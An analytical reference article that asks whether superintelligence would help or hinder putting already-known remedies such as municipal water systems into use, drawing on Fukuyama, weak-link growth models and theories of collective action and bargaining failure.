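# Would superintelligence make it easier or harder to fix problems we already know how to fix?

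## What the question asks, and why known fixes go unused

Many serious harms persist although people know how to stop them. Some cities still lack safe tap water long after engineers learned to treat and pipe it, and some hospitals run software with flaws that the vendor has already fixed. Superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds the best human experts at nearly all cognitive work, might speed up the use of existing remedies, slow it down, or make little difference. This is a separate question from whether it would make discoveries.

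*Superintelligence Isn't Enough*, an October 2025 essay by the Stanford political scientist Francis Fukuyama, explains why superintelligence might do little to fix problems we already know how to fix. At a presentation Fukuyama attended, an engineer from a leading AI firm suggested that artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with human cognitive abilities) would soon be able to provide clean drinking water to struggling cities in the developing world. Fukuyama replies that people already know what a good municipal water system looks like, but residents do not want to pay higher charges. Unionised workers at the water authority do not want to lose their jobs to automation, and business owners do not want crews tearing up the street. The finance minister has other priorities and cannot raise taxes. Many poor countries also have water mafias, which buy water where it is cheap, resell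 it at extortionate prices and are ready to use violence against anyone who gets in their way. Fukuyama writes that a superintelligent machine might understand these obstacles but would have "no way of overcoming them".

He disputes the forecast of explosive economic growth. He accepts for the sake of argument that AGI will arrive, and he expects large productivity gains from it. But he denies that intelligence is the binding constraint, the input whose shortage holds back everything else. In his view, materials run short, new products need long trial and error in the physical world, and politics gets in the way.

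Fukuyama's water example is an illustration, since he names no city and measures nothing. He also puts people with quite different reasons for standing in the way under one heading, "political and social." A shopkeeper loses some weeks of trade, which the city could pay for. The water seller, who has a gun, loses a livelihood. The finance minister may lose nothing and simply be short of money. A very capable machine might help with one of these obstacles but not another.

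### Known but unfixed

A known-but-unfixed problem is a harm that persists because people have not put a known, workable remedy to use. Implementation is everything it takes to make a known remedy work in practice: funding, permission, building, adoption and upkeep. Alzheimer's disease is not a known-but-unfixed problem because nobody can reverse it. A health ministry with unlimited money and goodwill would still have no remedy to roll out.

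Mathematics offers a purer case of an unsolved problem. The Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of the prime numbers, stood open until November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step, and two organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified it a day later. Nobody had to dig up a street or give up a job first. (Even here an institution lagged. As International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported in December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to pay its $1 million prize, because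 it wrote the rules before AI could do such work.)

Some problems have been solved in outline, but nobody has worked out how to apply the remedy in a particular place. Fukuyama describes city water partly this way when he says that people lack an implementation plan for "city X". If they do lack one, he has conceded a good deal, because a superintelligence would presumably be very good at making plans. If the finance minister already has a sound plan and isn't using it, a better one adds little. Most real cases involve both missing plans and unused ones, and much of the disagreement over superintelligence is about how much each matters.

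### Six obstacles

A workable remedy can go unused for at least six reasons, and often for several at once.

1. Missing local detail. In Flint, Michigan, where lead from old pipes got into the tap water after 2014, the remedy was to dig up the lead pipes, but the city's records did not reliably show which houses had them. Politics has its own local detail. Fukuyama told Joseph Walker, in *Francis Fukuyama — AGI and the Recommencement of History*, that things doable in China are not doable in India, or are doable only in some Indian states.

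2. Lack of money, materials or labour. People know how to build clean energy, as Uncaged Minds' *To What Extent Is Intelligence the Bottleneck?* points out. Supply chains and land hold it back, along with politics, and no brilliant physicist is going to conjure up either.

3. Limited administrative capacity or attention. An office may have both the permission and the budget and still not get round to the job. Microsoft issued a repair for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to disrupt British hospitals that had not installed the repair. The government version of this shortage goes by the name of weak state capacity. In Dalmia, in *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?*, Fukuyama debates the economist Tyler Cowen, who comes from a very different political tradition but also thinks that a liberal state needs a working bureaucracy to deliver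 public goods.

4. Losers who can block. People want cheaper housing but not always in their own neighbourhood, as the writer Dror Poleg observes, and a zoning board gives them somewhere to stop it. Fukuyama's word for a system in which private interest groups can keep the state from building things is "vetocracy", which he discusses with Dalmia, in *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative*.

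5. Failure to coordinate or trust. Poleg's example is traffic. A car that cuts through a side street may save its passenger three minutes and slow down a whole neighbourhood. Making every car superintelligent would not cure this, since each would still look for its own passenger's fastest route. A shared system that slowed some cars and sent others the long way round might cure it, provided that passengers accepted their share of the delay.

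6. Conflict of values. Some people understand a remedy, would lose no money by it, and still do not want it. Voters in Portland, Oregon, turned down fluoride in their water supply in 2013. Fluoride reduces tooth decay, but some opponents objected to a government dosing people without their consent.

### Three roles for the system

The answer also depends on the role a superintelligence plays. It could be an adviser that answers questions while people do the rest. It could be a tool that carries out work for whoever controls it, whether a ministry or a water mafia. Or it could be an independent actor that pursues its own objectives. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, a 2026 essay in Persuasion, bases its case for a ban on the assumption that superintelligent systems would be independent actors beyond human control.

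Both lists were made for this reference and are not standard taxonomies. Their categories can overlap, since a mayor who follows every piece of advice has in effect let the adviser govern.

Fukuyama's claim that there is "no way of overcoming them" is most plausible for an adviser that can only talk, though talk sometimes persuades. The claim is less obviously true for a tool that designs the pipes, drafts the tenders and runs the billing, and it is probably false for an independent actor with enough power. Fukuyama does not expect machines to remain advisers. He told Walker that he suspects people will end up delegating life-and-death decisions to them, and in a later podcast episode, *Francis Fukuyama on Agentic AI and the Problem of Delegation*, he warns that people will delegate too much. That warning is compatible with the water essay if the essay is about advice and the warning is about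 authority, but the essay then leaves open what happens once a city hands over some authority.

How much AI would help also depends on the obstacle. A backlog of unprocessed permits is a shortage of clerical and analytical work, which an AI tool can supply. An AI adviser could tell the mayor how to buy out the armed water sellers, but the sellers could ask the same adviser how to frighten the mayor. Better evidence about teeth would not answer the Portland voter who objects to fluoridation on principle, and if a machine added the fluoride anyway, that voter would consider it a new wrong.

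### Why it might get easier, and why it might get harder

On the hopeful view, more intelligence produces cheaper remedies, better plans and better deals. Cheaper remedies would weaken several obstacles at once. If a city could lay pipes at a tenth of the cost and without open trenches, the minister and the shopkeeper would both have less to object to. A good enough negotiator might find terms on which the water authority's staff would rather accept the new system than fight it. Wealth would help too. Fukuyama reports serious discussion of growth at 10 to 20 per cent a year, where 2 to 3 per cent now counts as substantial. He doubts that the planet has the resources for it, but even half that rate could give governments much more money for pipes. Poleg, who is mostly a sceptic, allows that AI's real advantage may be an ability to coordinate, persuade, monitor and enforce at a scale that no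 human institution could match. Some writers go further and argue that greater intelligence alone would let agents overcome most coordination failures.

Sceptics answer that intelligence is not scarce. Fukuyama notes that human beings together already have more cognitive ability than at any earlier time, and the cities still lack water. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which the economist Glen Weyl said that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective, self-regulating system. If he is right, many harms have persisted despite it. But intelligence scattered among billions of people with opposed aims may achieve much less than the same amount applied to one plan, which weakens the comparison.

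The more worrying part of the sceptical case is that intelligence also helps people who want to block a fix. Uncaged Minds describes a hypothetical large bureaucracy that is given a superb planning system and uses it to make better slide decks defending what it already planned to do. Even if both sides get equal help, one may benefit more. An opponent may gain more from a clever assistant when a project needs twenty consents and a single refusal can stop it, though the builder probably gains more when the help consists of cutting costs. The sceptics are therefore making two separate claims. If intelligence is merely not scarce, a superintelligence would leave known problems about where they are, but if it strengthens opponents, some of those problems would get worse.

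### How far current systems are from superintelligence

"Nearly all cognitive work" includes bargaining, persuading and judging what a particular city council will tolerate, as well as mathematics and code. Some uses of the word "superintelligence" add further conditions. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, which reports a warning by Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, that superintelligence "is arriving", describes it as an AI that also improves itself. The definition here requires only the ability, however the system acquired it.

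Fukuyama told Walker that political intelligence is very different from the mathematical kind because it depends wholly on context, and that it would be very hard for a computer to give proper weight to the experiences a good political leader draws on. Because the definition of superintelligence is broad, a machine with that weakness would not qualify, even if it excelled at mathematics. An argument about what a superintelligence could do therefore has to address whether political skill would be enough, rather than whether machines will acquire it soon.

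At the end of 2026, AI systems are strong but uneven. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, reports fast gains. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) says leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who judged none of them useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. Experiments and field studies so far therefore concern systems that are well short of superintelligence and weakest in the judgment that much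 of implementation requires.

### Why the question bears on catastrophic risk

Some of the largest dangers are at least partly problems that people know how to fix but haven't. Uncaged Minds counts pandemics among the harms that people already know how to reduce, and attributes the failure to reduce them to incentives, culture, habits and governance. Familiar measures such as stockpiling protective equipment and detecting outbreaks early compete for money with needs that voters can see today. Insecure software is a similar problem, because a published fix doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it. The stakes there are rising. According to Persuasion's treaty essay, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because the model had an unprecedented ability to carry out cyberattacks.

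The pace of AI development belongs on the same list. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz summarises a METR investigation of Anthropic, which found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range is wide, about 1.3 to 3 times), probably mostly because AI now does some of the research. The treaty essay proposes an international prohibition, the United States has set up voluntary reviews of models before release, and Mowshowitz says the companies could choose to stop. People dispute whether a ban would work, so these are partial remedies at best, and any company or country that holds back alone runs the risk that its rivals will carry on.

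A superintelligence that people could control might arrive in time to help with the next pandemic or a backlog of software repairs. But it cannot help with the last problem, deciding how carefully to build the first superintelligence, because people will already have built it. If they are going to slow down, they will have to do so with their existing institutions and whatever help weaker systems can give.

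## Economic models of what extra intelligence is worth

Economists treat intelligence as one input among several and work out how much more an economy, a laboratory or a building project would produce if intelligence became almost free while the other inputs stayed scarce. They can do this without guessing what a superintelligence would come up with.

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, suggested asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. He based the question on the idea of a marginal return, the extra output from one more unit of an input. For example, an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots. The system he had in mind would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and would run as millions of copies, at 10 to 100 times human speed.

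Amodei lists five things that could hold even that system back. The outside world moves at its own speed, so an experiment on living cells takes as long as the cells take to grow. Data may be lacking, as in particle physics, which has plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them far ahead. People impose constraints through laws, habits and the behaviour of governments, and he thinks that regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. The fifth constraint is physical laws.

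Amodei's list fits the six obstacles to using a known remedy rather badly. Missing local detail is a need for data, and slow building is partly due to the speed of the outside world. But the list leaves out money, and overloaded offices, opposition from people who would lose out, distrust and conflicts of values all have to fit under "constraints from humans". That may not matter much in biology, where Amodei begins and the cure is often unknown. When people already have a remedy, though, most of the difficulty falls under that one item.

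Amodei expects every limit except physical law to loosen over time as people and AI use intelligence to get around it. Better laboratory methods might replace slow animal experiments, and a bigger particle accelerator would supply missing data. He suggests getting around human constraints by improving the clinical trial system or creating new jurisdictions where trials involve less bureaucracy. Creating new jurisdictions works for trials because they can be moved, but a city's water pipes have to be laid in that city, so the project has to deal with the local council and water sellers.

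### A ten-year water project

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a water project takes ten years: one to design, three to build and six to get everyone's agreement and the money. A machine that designs the system in an afternoon saves about a year. If it also halves the time spent getting agreement and money, the project takes about six years.

The machine's value therefore depends mostly on whether it can shorten the six-year agreement stage. It might, since a better design could be easier to agree on. But objectors can use a machine too. If each commissions a rival design and a new legal opinion, and the agreement stage grows from six years to eight, the city waits eleven years for its water even though design is now instant.

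### The weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, do a similar sum for the American economy. Both are economists at Stanford. (This Jones is Charles. Another economist, Benjamin Jones, wrote the research model described further on.) They picture production as a long list of tasks, all of them necessary. A person or a machine can do each one, and firms switch to the machine when it becomes cheaper. Total output Y depends on the amount Yᵢ of each task, with a weight αᵢ for its importance:

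Y = [ Σ αᵢ · Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can replace another. When σ is below 1, even a large amount of one task cannot make up for a lack of another, so the scarcest tasks become weak links that limit total output.

Now suppose that one input becomes unlimited while the supply of everything else stays the same. Because σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the unlimited input's term in the sum shrinks to zero. In a competitive market that term used to make up a fraction s of the sum, where s is the input's share of total income. The sum therefore falls to 1−s of its old value. Output is the sum raised to another negative power, so it rises, by the factor

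(1−s)^(−σ/(1−σ))

The table gives the result for three income shares and three elasticities.

| Income share of the unlimited input | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.20 |
| 30% | 1.17 | 1.43 | about 25 |
| 60% | 1.48 | 2.50 | about 3,800 |

In the middle row, an unlimited supply of an input that earns 30 per cent of income makes the economy 17 per cent richer or 25 times richer, depending on σ. At σ = 1 the gain is infinite. People who disagree sharply about how AI will affect growth may therefore agree about what the machines will be able to do and disagree only about σ.

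They may also differ over which inputs count as intelligence. Software earns about 2 per cent of American GDP, so unlimited software would add only about 1 per cent to output at Jones and Tonetti's preferred σ of 0.3. If machines did all the cognitive work that someone could do from a computer, which Jones and Tonetti put at a third of GDP, they calculate a gain of 18 per cent (the formula gives nearer 19). They expect people to keep some tasks for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten classroom and negotiating a delicate business deal. Rewiring requires physical work. But a superintelligence would by definition negotiate better than any human expert, so at least some negotiation should be counted as work that becomes unlimited, although the other party might not want to deal with a machine.

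### Is σ really that low?

Jones and Tonetti give two kinds of evidence for a σ of 0.3. The first is estimates of how easily capital replaces labour, and the recent ones they cite run from about 0.3 to 0.7. In their model these are upper limits on σ, because firms that can also switch tasks from people to machines have more room to adjust. The second is the share of income going to computers as computing became cheap. It rose from 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent, even though computing power has grown enormously. Weak links would produce this pattern by limiting the value of an abundant input.

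The old estimates are decent evidence about computers but may be weaker evidence about superintelligence. Charles Jones (2026) observes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. A superintelligence would make those decisions too, so its arrival would be more like a fall in the price of making them than another fall in the price of arithmetic. The old estimates also come from a world in which quantities changed by moderate amounts. Nobody has observed what happens when a third of the economy's inputs become unlimited, and the formula assumes that σ stays constant even then.

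σ could also be lower than history suggests, below 0.3, if the tasks left over after AI are harder to do without than the ones left over after computers.

### How fast the weak links go

The table is a snapshot, but machines keep taking over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data since 1950 to see how quickly this might happen. To measure past automation, they had ChatGPT's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. They call this measurement "heroic". By this estimate, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

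They then estimate that 87 per cent of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared if firms had kept improving their machines but never used them for tasks they weren't already doing in 1950. Most of the growth therefore depended on using machines for more tasks, not just on improving them. However, the estimate relies heavily on ChatGPT's figures for the rate of automation. If the true rate was half as high, machines in private business improved 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, rather than 3.6.

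They simulate two cases for the future. In one, automation continues as it has across private business. Growth rises from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13 per cent above the old trend. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and in the model income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential task always needs a person. These figures come from the March 2026 version, which they mark as preliminary. In a talk that May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) showed slightly faster paths. The three growth rates labelled on the fast path rose from 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6 per cent to 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 per cent.

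The slow and fast cases are mathematically closer than they appear from their results. In both, automation produces ideas, which produce more automation. Growth explodes if the strength of that loop exceeds 1, and it is 0.95 in the slow case and 2.06 in the fast one. Even in the slow case, growth eventually approaches 19 per cent a year, though only after a very long transition. But if 5 per cent of tasks stay human for ever, unlimited output on the other 95 per cent multiplies total output by about 3.6 at σ = 0.3, and growth then falls back to the rate at which people themselves improve.

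How much the extra income would help a remedy that lacks only money depends on the path. On the slower path, a finance minister would hardly notice 13 per cent more income spread over more than three decades. On the fast path, the city could probably afford its pipes several times over by 2050. But the data are American, and the model doesn't establish how much of the new income would reach a poor city elsewhere.

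Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks little in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI. A new idea in the model improves every task by a fixed rule, whereas real companies would aim their research at whichever bottleneck held them back most. The equations don't separately include AI research that improves AI, or digital workers, which a company could copy at will and which might relieve the shortage of human labour that slows growth. People and machines may also do a bottleneck task together, so that a better machine speeds up the person. And AI may change some of the parameters that Jones and Tonetti take from the past, such as how readily old ideas lead to new ones. Coey admits that such extensions are much easier to suggest than to build.

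His point about directed research is strong where somebody profits from removing the bottleneck. A pipe-laying firm, for example, would pay for a machine that digs faster. The point is weaker where people profit from the bottleneck, as the water mafias do, because they spend money to keep it in place. Digital workers would help most where an office has too few clerks, as with a backlog of permits, if the law lets a machine process the applications.

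### When intelligence saturates

Robots could remove many physical weak links. The most optimistic forecasters expect robots that can do general manual work about as well as a typical person by around 2030. If they are right, human labour would stop being the bottleneck, and historical estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) would lose most of their relevance. Energy and materials would presumably become the next limits.

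Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, give a reason to expect this to take longer. They report that the price of a given AI task halves about every six months. The average industrial robot cost more than $100,000 in 1995 and about $20,000 in 2025, and the decline is slowing. AI prices would fall by the same proportion in about fourteen months at the rate they give. The comparison is rough because industrial robots are not general-purpose robots, but it suggests that mental work will become cheap well before physical work does.

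Their model divides the economy accordingly. A physical sector P contains everything that acts on the world, from an arm to an excavator's shovel, and an intelligence sector I decides how to use it. Output is

Y = [ τ·P^ρ + (1−τ)·I^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where τ is the weight of the physical sector and ρ equals 1−1/σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative. As intelligence grows without limit, I^ρ goes to zero and output levels off at τ^(1/ρ)·P, a ceiling that depends only on physical capacity. Kording and Marinescu call this intelligence saturation. With perfect intelligence the excavator wastes no movement at all, but it is still one excavator. In a school, AI might improve the teaching materials a great deal, and somebody would still have to manage the classroom.

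They set σ at 0.6. No one has measured it for physical work and intelligence, so they use the figure for capital and labour in American manufacturing, reasoning that capital resembles the physical input and labour resembles the intelligence.

Their other evidence is mixed. They note that cognitive ability dips slightly among the very highest earners, and that researchers running a long-term study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel laureates because their IQs were too low. We can learn something from this about IQ tests within the human range, but not much about a machine far outside it. Information technology added at most about one percentage point a year to growth at its peak. This evidence is more relevant, but it has the same weakness as the evidence from computers above. They also cite the falling productivity of research, where more scientists produce smaller advances. That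 could mean the returns to intelligence have saturated, but it could equally mean the remaining problems are harder and need more intelligence.

In the model, automation also moves workers out of intelligence jobs and into physical ones. This helps projects that lack labour, since former office workers could lay pipes, install equipment or look after patients. It may hurt the workers, though, because under the baseline assumptions wages first rise and then fall as automation proceeds. If a fix arrives while wages are falling, it might have less support than one would expect from the output figures.

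The ceiling disappears if intelligence can substitute for physical work, and Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that technology may gradually turn physical tasks into virtual ones. A video consultation that replaces a trip to a distant clinic is a small example. How far this can go varies a lot between remedies, since much medical advice can be given remotely but water has to be physically delivered.

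### Faster research, and what to do with the spare money

Superintelligence might also get around an obstacle by inventing a cheaper remedy, so the speed of research matters even for problems with a known fix. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) applies Amodei's question to a laboratory with a fixed budget. In his model, progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how much the remaining tasks limit the research as a whole.

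If a laboratory spends a third of its budget on machines, and those machines become infinitely productive while people keep doing the rest of the work, research goes 2.25 times as fast. If AI can take over only half of the machine tasks, because the others need microscopes or particle accelerators, research goes 1.44 times as fast. The gains are far larger when machines also take over human tasks. With infinitely capable machines doing a quarter of the work that human researchers do now, progress could be four times as fast, and at 90 per cent it could be 225 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over roughly half of the human tasks, no matter how productive they are at the tasks they already do.

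These results assume bottlenecks of a particular strength, equivalent to σ = 0.5. Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study he co-wrote of hundreds of scientific and technical fields, which found about this value for the median field. However, that study estimated the value from differences in the people on a team, not differences in machines. Bottlenecks have the same strength in Amdahl's Law, the rule for how much faster a computer runs when engineers speed up only part of it. The water project also follows this rule. If one stage takes a tenth of the project's ten years, making that stage instant cuts the total to nine years.

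Benjamin Jones's model gives a gain of a factor of 2.25, but Jones and Tonetti's formula gives only 1.5 for the same share of one third and the same σ of 0.5. In Benjamin Jones's model, the laboratory uses its savings on machines to hire more researchers, which multiplies the result by a further 1.5. Jones and Tonetti's static calculation holds the supply of everything else fixed. If the people and equipment freed by unlimited cognitive work could all move to the remaining tasks, their gain of 18 or 19 per cent would become about 78 per cent. The results therefore depend heavily on whether, for example, a redundant analyst can retrain as an electrician and would be allowed to work on a city's infrastructure.

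The value of extra intelligence also varies by field. A superintelligence could enormously speed up pure mathematics and software, where thinking is nearly the whole job, but drug development and particle physics need long experiments. Benjamin Jones describes a "double bottleneck", in which slow steps hold back research and slow fields then hold back the economy, because it needs advances in many fields at once. A known remedy is already past the first bottleneck, the research itself. Faster research would help mainly by redesigning the remedy to need less money, less digging or fewer permissions, and the gain depends on whether the redesign removes the step that was causing the delay.

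### Harm needs only one broken link

Weak links slow down benefits, but Charles Jones points out in his essay that they may speed up harm, because improving a chain means strengthening nearly all its links, while a saboteur only has to break one. In his example, a malicious user could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

Breaking a necessary step affects a service much more than perfecting it does. If a service has ten necessary steps and each works nine times out of ten, all ten work together about 35 per cent of the time. Perfecting one step raises that to 39 per cent, while breaking one lowers it to zero. In the weak-link formula with σ below 1, unlimited software likewise adds a per cent or two to output, while having no software reduces output to zero.

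Real systems are less brittle than that. Hospitals can go back to paper for a week, banks keep backups, and a good enough AI could help defenders find and repair the weak step before anyone attacks it. Still, defences may take longer to put in place than attacks, because safer software and better pandemic defences require many organisations to act, each with its own budget and delays, whereas an attacker may need only one that has not acted yet. In his May talk, Charles Jones argued for preparing in the years before the large gains arrive, since the downside risks could come sooner. He thinks spending $100 billion a year on AI safety, a third of one per cent of American GDP, would be easy to justify.

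### What the output models leave out

All these models measure how much an economy or a laboratory produces, and solving many of the problems we already know how to fix would barely change that amount. Clean water for a poor district adds very little to world output, even if it saves many children's lives. Output could also double without the district getting clean water.

The models also can't represent a person's refusal. They can represent the agreement stage only as a slow task, like curing concrete, which more or better inputs speed up. But a shop owner who refuses to have the street dug up has made a decision, and she can change it in response to what the builder does. Speeding up the application may only make her refuse sooner.

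She may even gain from everyone else's progress. Charles Jones notes in his talk that weak links earn high returns because they are the scarce inputs. Suppose AI makes the pipes $4 million cheaper, but the project still needs her consent. The project can now afford to pay her up to $4 million more, and if she knows this, she has a reason to hold out for it.

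## Theories of blocked reform and failed bargaining

If new pipes are worth more to the city than the roadworks cost the shop owner, some payment would leave both sides better off, yet even clever people often fail to find it. Some explanations rest on ignorance or the difficulty of organising, and a superintelligence could do a lot about both. But several of the best-known theories assume that everyone involved is already perfectly rational, so the failures they describe could persist however clever people became.

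### Too many people with too little at stake

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. Each person gets the benefit whether or not they helped to win it, so each does better by leaving the work to the others. Economists call this a collective action problem, and it is worse in large groups whose members each have a little at stake than in small groups whose members each have a lot.

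Suppose a reform would save each of 100,000 residents $20 and cost each of 40 water sellers $25,000. The residents would gain $2 million in total, and the sellers would lose $1 million. A $10 donation to either side's campaign changes the reform's chance of passing by one in a thousand. That change is worth 2 cents to a resident and $25 to a seller, so only the sellers donate, and the reform fails.

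A superintelligent adviser would only help a resident work out the 2 cents more exactly. The psychologist Robyn Dawes stressed in 1980 that such dilemmas persist even when everybody fully understands the harm, unless someone can enforce cooperation (recounted in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan, 2025).

An AI tool that did the campaigning could make more difference than one that gave advice. Much of a campaign consists of reading notices, drafting letters and finding out who else cares. If software could do a resident's share for one cent, contributing would be worth it. The sellers' costs would fall too, but 40 people with $25,000 each at stake can organise without help, so the residents would probably gain more. Software could also sign conditional pledges, under which a resident gives $10 only if 50,000 neighbours do the same. She would then not risk wasting her money, but she would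 still prefer that 50,000 other people paid, and software acting in her interest might advise her to wait for them.

### Rulers who would lose power

Some people block a reform because it would make them lose power. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, argues that a ruler may refuse an innovation that would enrich the country if it would also make him easier to replace, since somebody else would then enjoy the proceeds. In their model, the rulers who block change are neither very secure nor facing strong competition. Rulers who face strong competition tend to accept change because they would lose office without it, and very secure rulers accept it because it doesn't threaten them.

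A better-informed ruler would stop blocking reforms he had wrongly feared, but he would also start blocking ones he had wrongly thought harmless. Nobody knows which mistake is more common, so it is hard to say whether good advice to rulers would help on balance. The model also has the unpleasant implication that if AI made a ruler's position unassailable, he might let the water project go ahead because he no longer had anything to fear from it.

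### Forecasts can pass a reform or kill it

Voters may reject a reform that would benefit most of them because they can't tell who the winners will be. Fernandez and Rodrik's *Resistance to Reform* (1991) showed that this can happen even when voters are rational, don't mind risk and know exactly how many people will win and lose.

The standard illustration has 100 voters. A reform would give 51 of them 5 each and take 1 from each of the other 49, for a net gain of 206. However, only 49 of the winners know that they will win. The other 51 voters know only that their group contains two winners and 49 losers, so each of them expects

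(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76

and votes no. The reform fails by 51 votes to 49. If a superintelligent adviser could identify the two missing winners, they would change their votes and it would pass by 51 to 49.

In the reverse case, 49 people gain 5 and 51 lose 1, but nobody knows in advance who will gain. The group's net gain is 49 × 5 − 51 × 1 = 194, so each of the 100 voters expects to gain 1.94 and votes yes. If an accurate forecast identified the losers, those 51 would vote no and defeat the reform, even though it would make the group richer. Better forecasting can therefore help a beneficial reform pass in some cases and defeat it in others.

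Fernandez and Rodrik, in *Resistance to Reform*, think that uncertainty does more to protect the status quo than to upset it. Voters who reject a reform never find out who would have benefited, so they go on rejecting it, but they can repeal a reform they accepted if it disappoints the majority. Ciccone, in a published comment with the same title, replies that people move into the kinds of work a reform favours and then vote to keep it, even if they would have rejected it with full information.

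Forecasts look more helpful for today's unfixed problems than the two examples suggest. They would come too late to stop the reforms that passed because voters didn't know who would gain or lose. Some reforms still waiting would pass if people knew who would gain, and accurate forecasts could provide that information. But the losers from new reforms would know from the start that they would lose.

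The evidence for the theory comes mainly from trade. Fernandez and Rodrik point to Taiwan and South Korea in the early 1960s, Chile in the 1970s and Turkey in the 1980s. In each case, an authoritarian government opened up trade against the wishes of business, and business later became the policy's firmest defender. This fits their model, though business owners may simply have adapted to a policy they couldn't stop.

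Some of the missing information may also be unobtainable. In the full model, a worker learns how well she would do in a new industry only after paying to retrain. A superintelligence might infer a good deal of this from her work record, but not everything. She would also have to trust the forecast. In the 100-voter example, someone who wants the reform to pass needs to mislead only two people, so voters would be right to ask who controls the superintelligence.

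It may be wrong to assume that voters are rational. In *Rodrik and Economic Policy Reform*, on Bet On It, the economist Bryan Caplan complains that Rodrik refused on principle to consider that voters might systematically underestimate the benefits of reform in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform* (1996). If they do, an honest adviser could help much more than in the 100-voter example, where nobody is mistaken. But a single vote rarely changes the outcome, so voters have little reason to ask for the advice.

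### Deals that both sides want and don't make

The shop owner has a different information problem. Only she knows how much the roadworks would cost her, and only the city knows how much it could afford to pay. She has a reason to overstate her losses, and the city has a reason to understate its budget. If they misstate these figures by too much, they lose a deal that both wanted.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no set of bargaining rules can fully cure this. They consider one buyer and one seller. Each knows what the object is worth to him and knows only the range within which the other's value might fall. The two ranges overlap, and a value may lie anywhere within its range. A good set of rules would have three properties:

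- It is voluntary, so nobody expects to lose by taking part.
- It pays for itself, without money from outside.
- It is efficient, so the sale happens whenever the object is worth more to the buyer than to the seller.

No rules have all three properties. The proof covers every possible procedure, because any bargaining game gives the same results as one in which each side privately reports a value to a broker and has no reason to lie. To remove the reason to lie when both values are equally likely to fall anywhere in the same range, the broker in effect has to promise each side the whole gain from the deal, which adds up to twice what the deal produces.

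Suppose the owner's loss and the city's top price could each be anything from nothing to $4 million, with every amount equally likely. The best possible procedure is for both sides to name a price in secret and, if the city's is higher, settle halfway between the two. Say the disruption would cost her $1.6 million and the city could pay $2.4 million. Her best strategy is to ask for about $2.07 million, and the city's is to offer about $1.93 million. Her price is higher, so they make no deal, even though one would have left them $800,000 better off in total.

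In general, they reach agreement only when the city's value exceeds hers by at least a quarter of the range, here $1 million. On a scale from 0 to 1, a perfect procedure would yield an average gain of 1/6. This one yields 9/64, about 84 per cent as much. They miss seven out of every sixteen worthwhile deals, but those are the deals with the least to gain. More intelligence wouldn't raise these gains, since both sides are already playing perfectly.

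*Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) treats private information as a fundamental transaction cost in international agreements as well as in sales. An AI that found partners and drafted contracts for free would not remove this cost.

The theorem matters less for remedies with very large benefits. If everybody knows that the pipes are worth at least $5 million to the city and that no owner could lose more than $4 million, the city can offer a little over $4 million and any sensible owner will accept. But if the project needs twenty owners to agree, the city can't afford to offer each of them that much. If it makes smaller offers, each with a 95 per cent chance of acceptance, the chance that all twenty accept is only 36 per cent.

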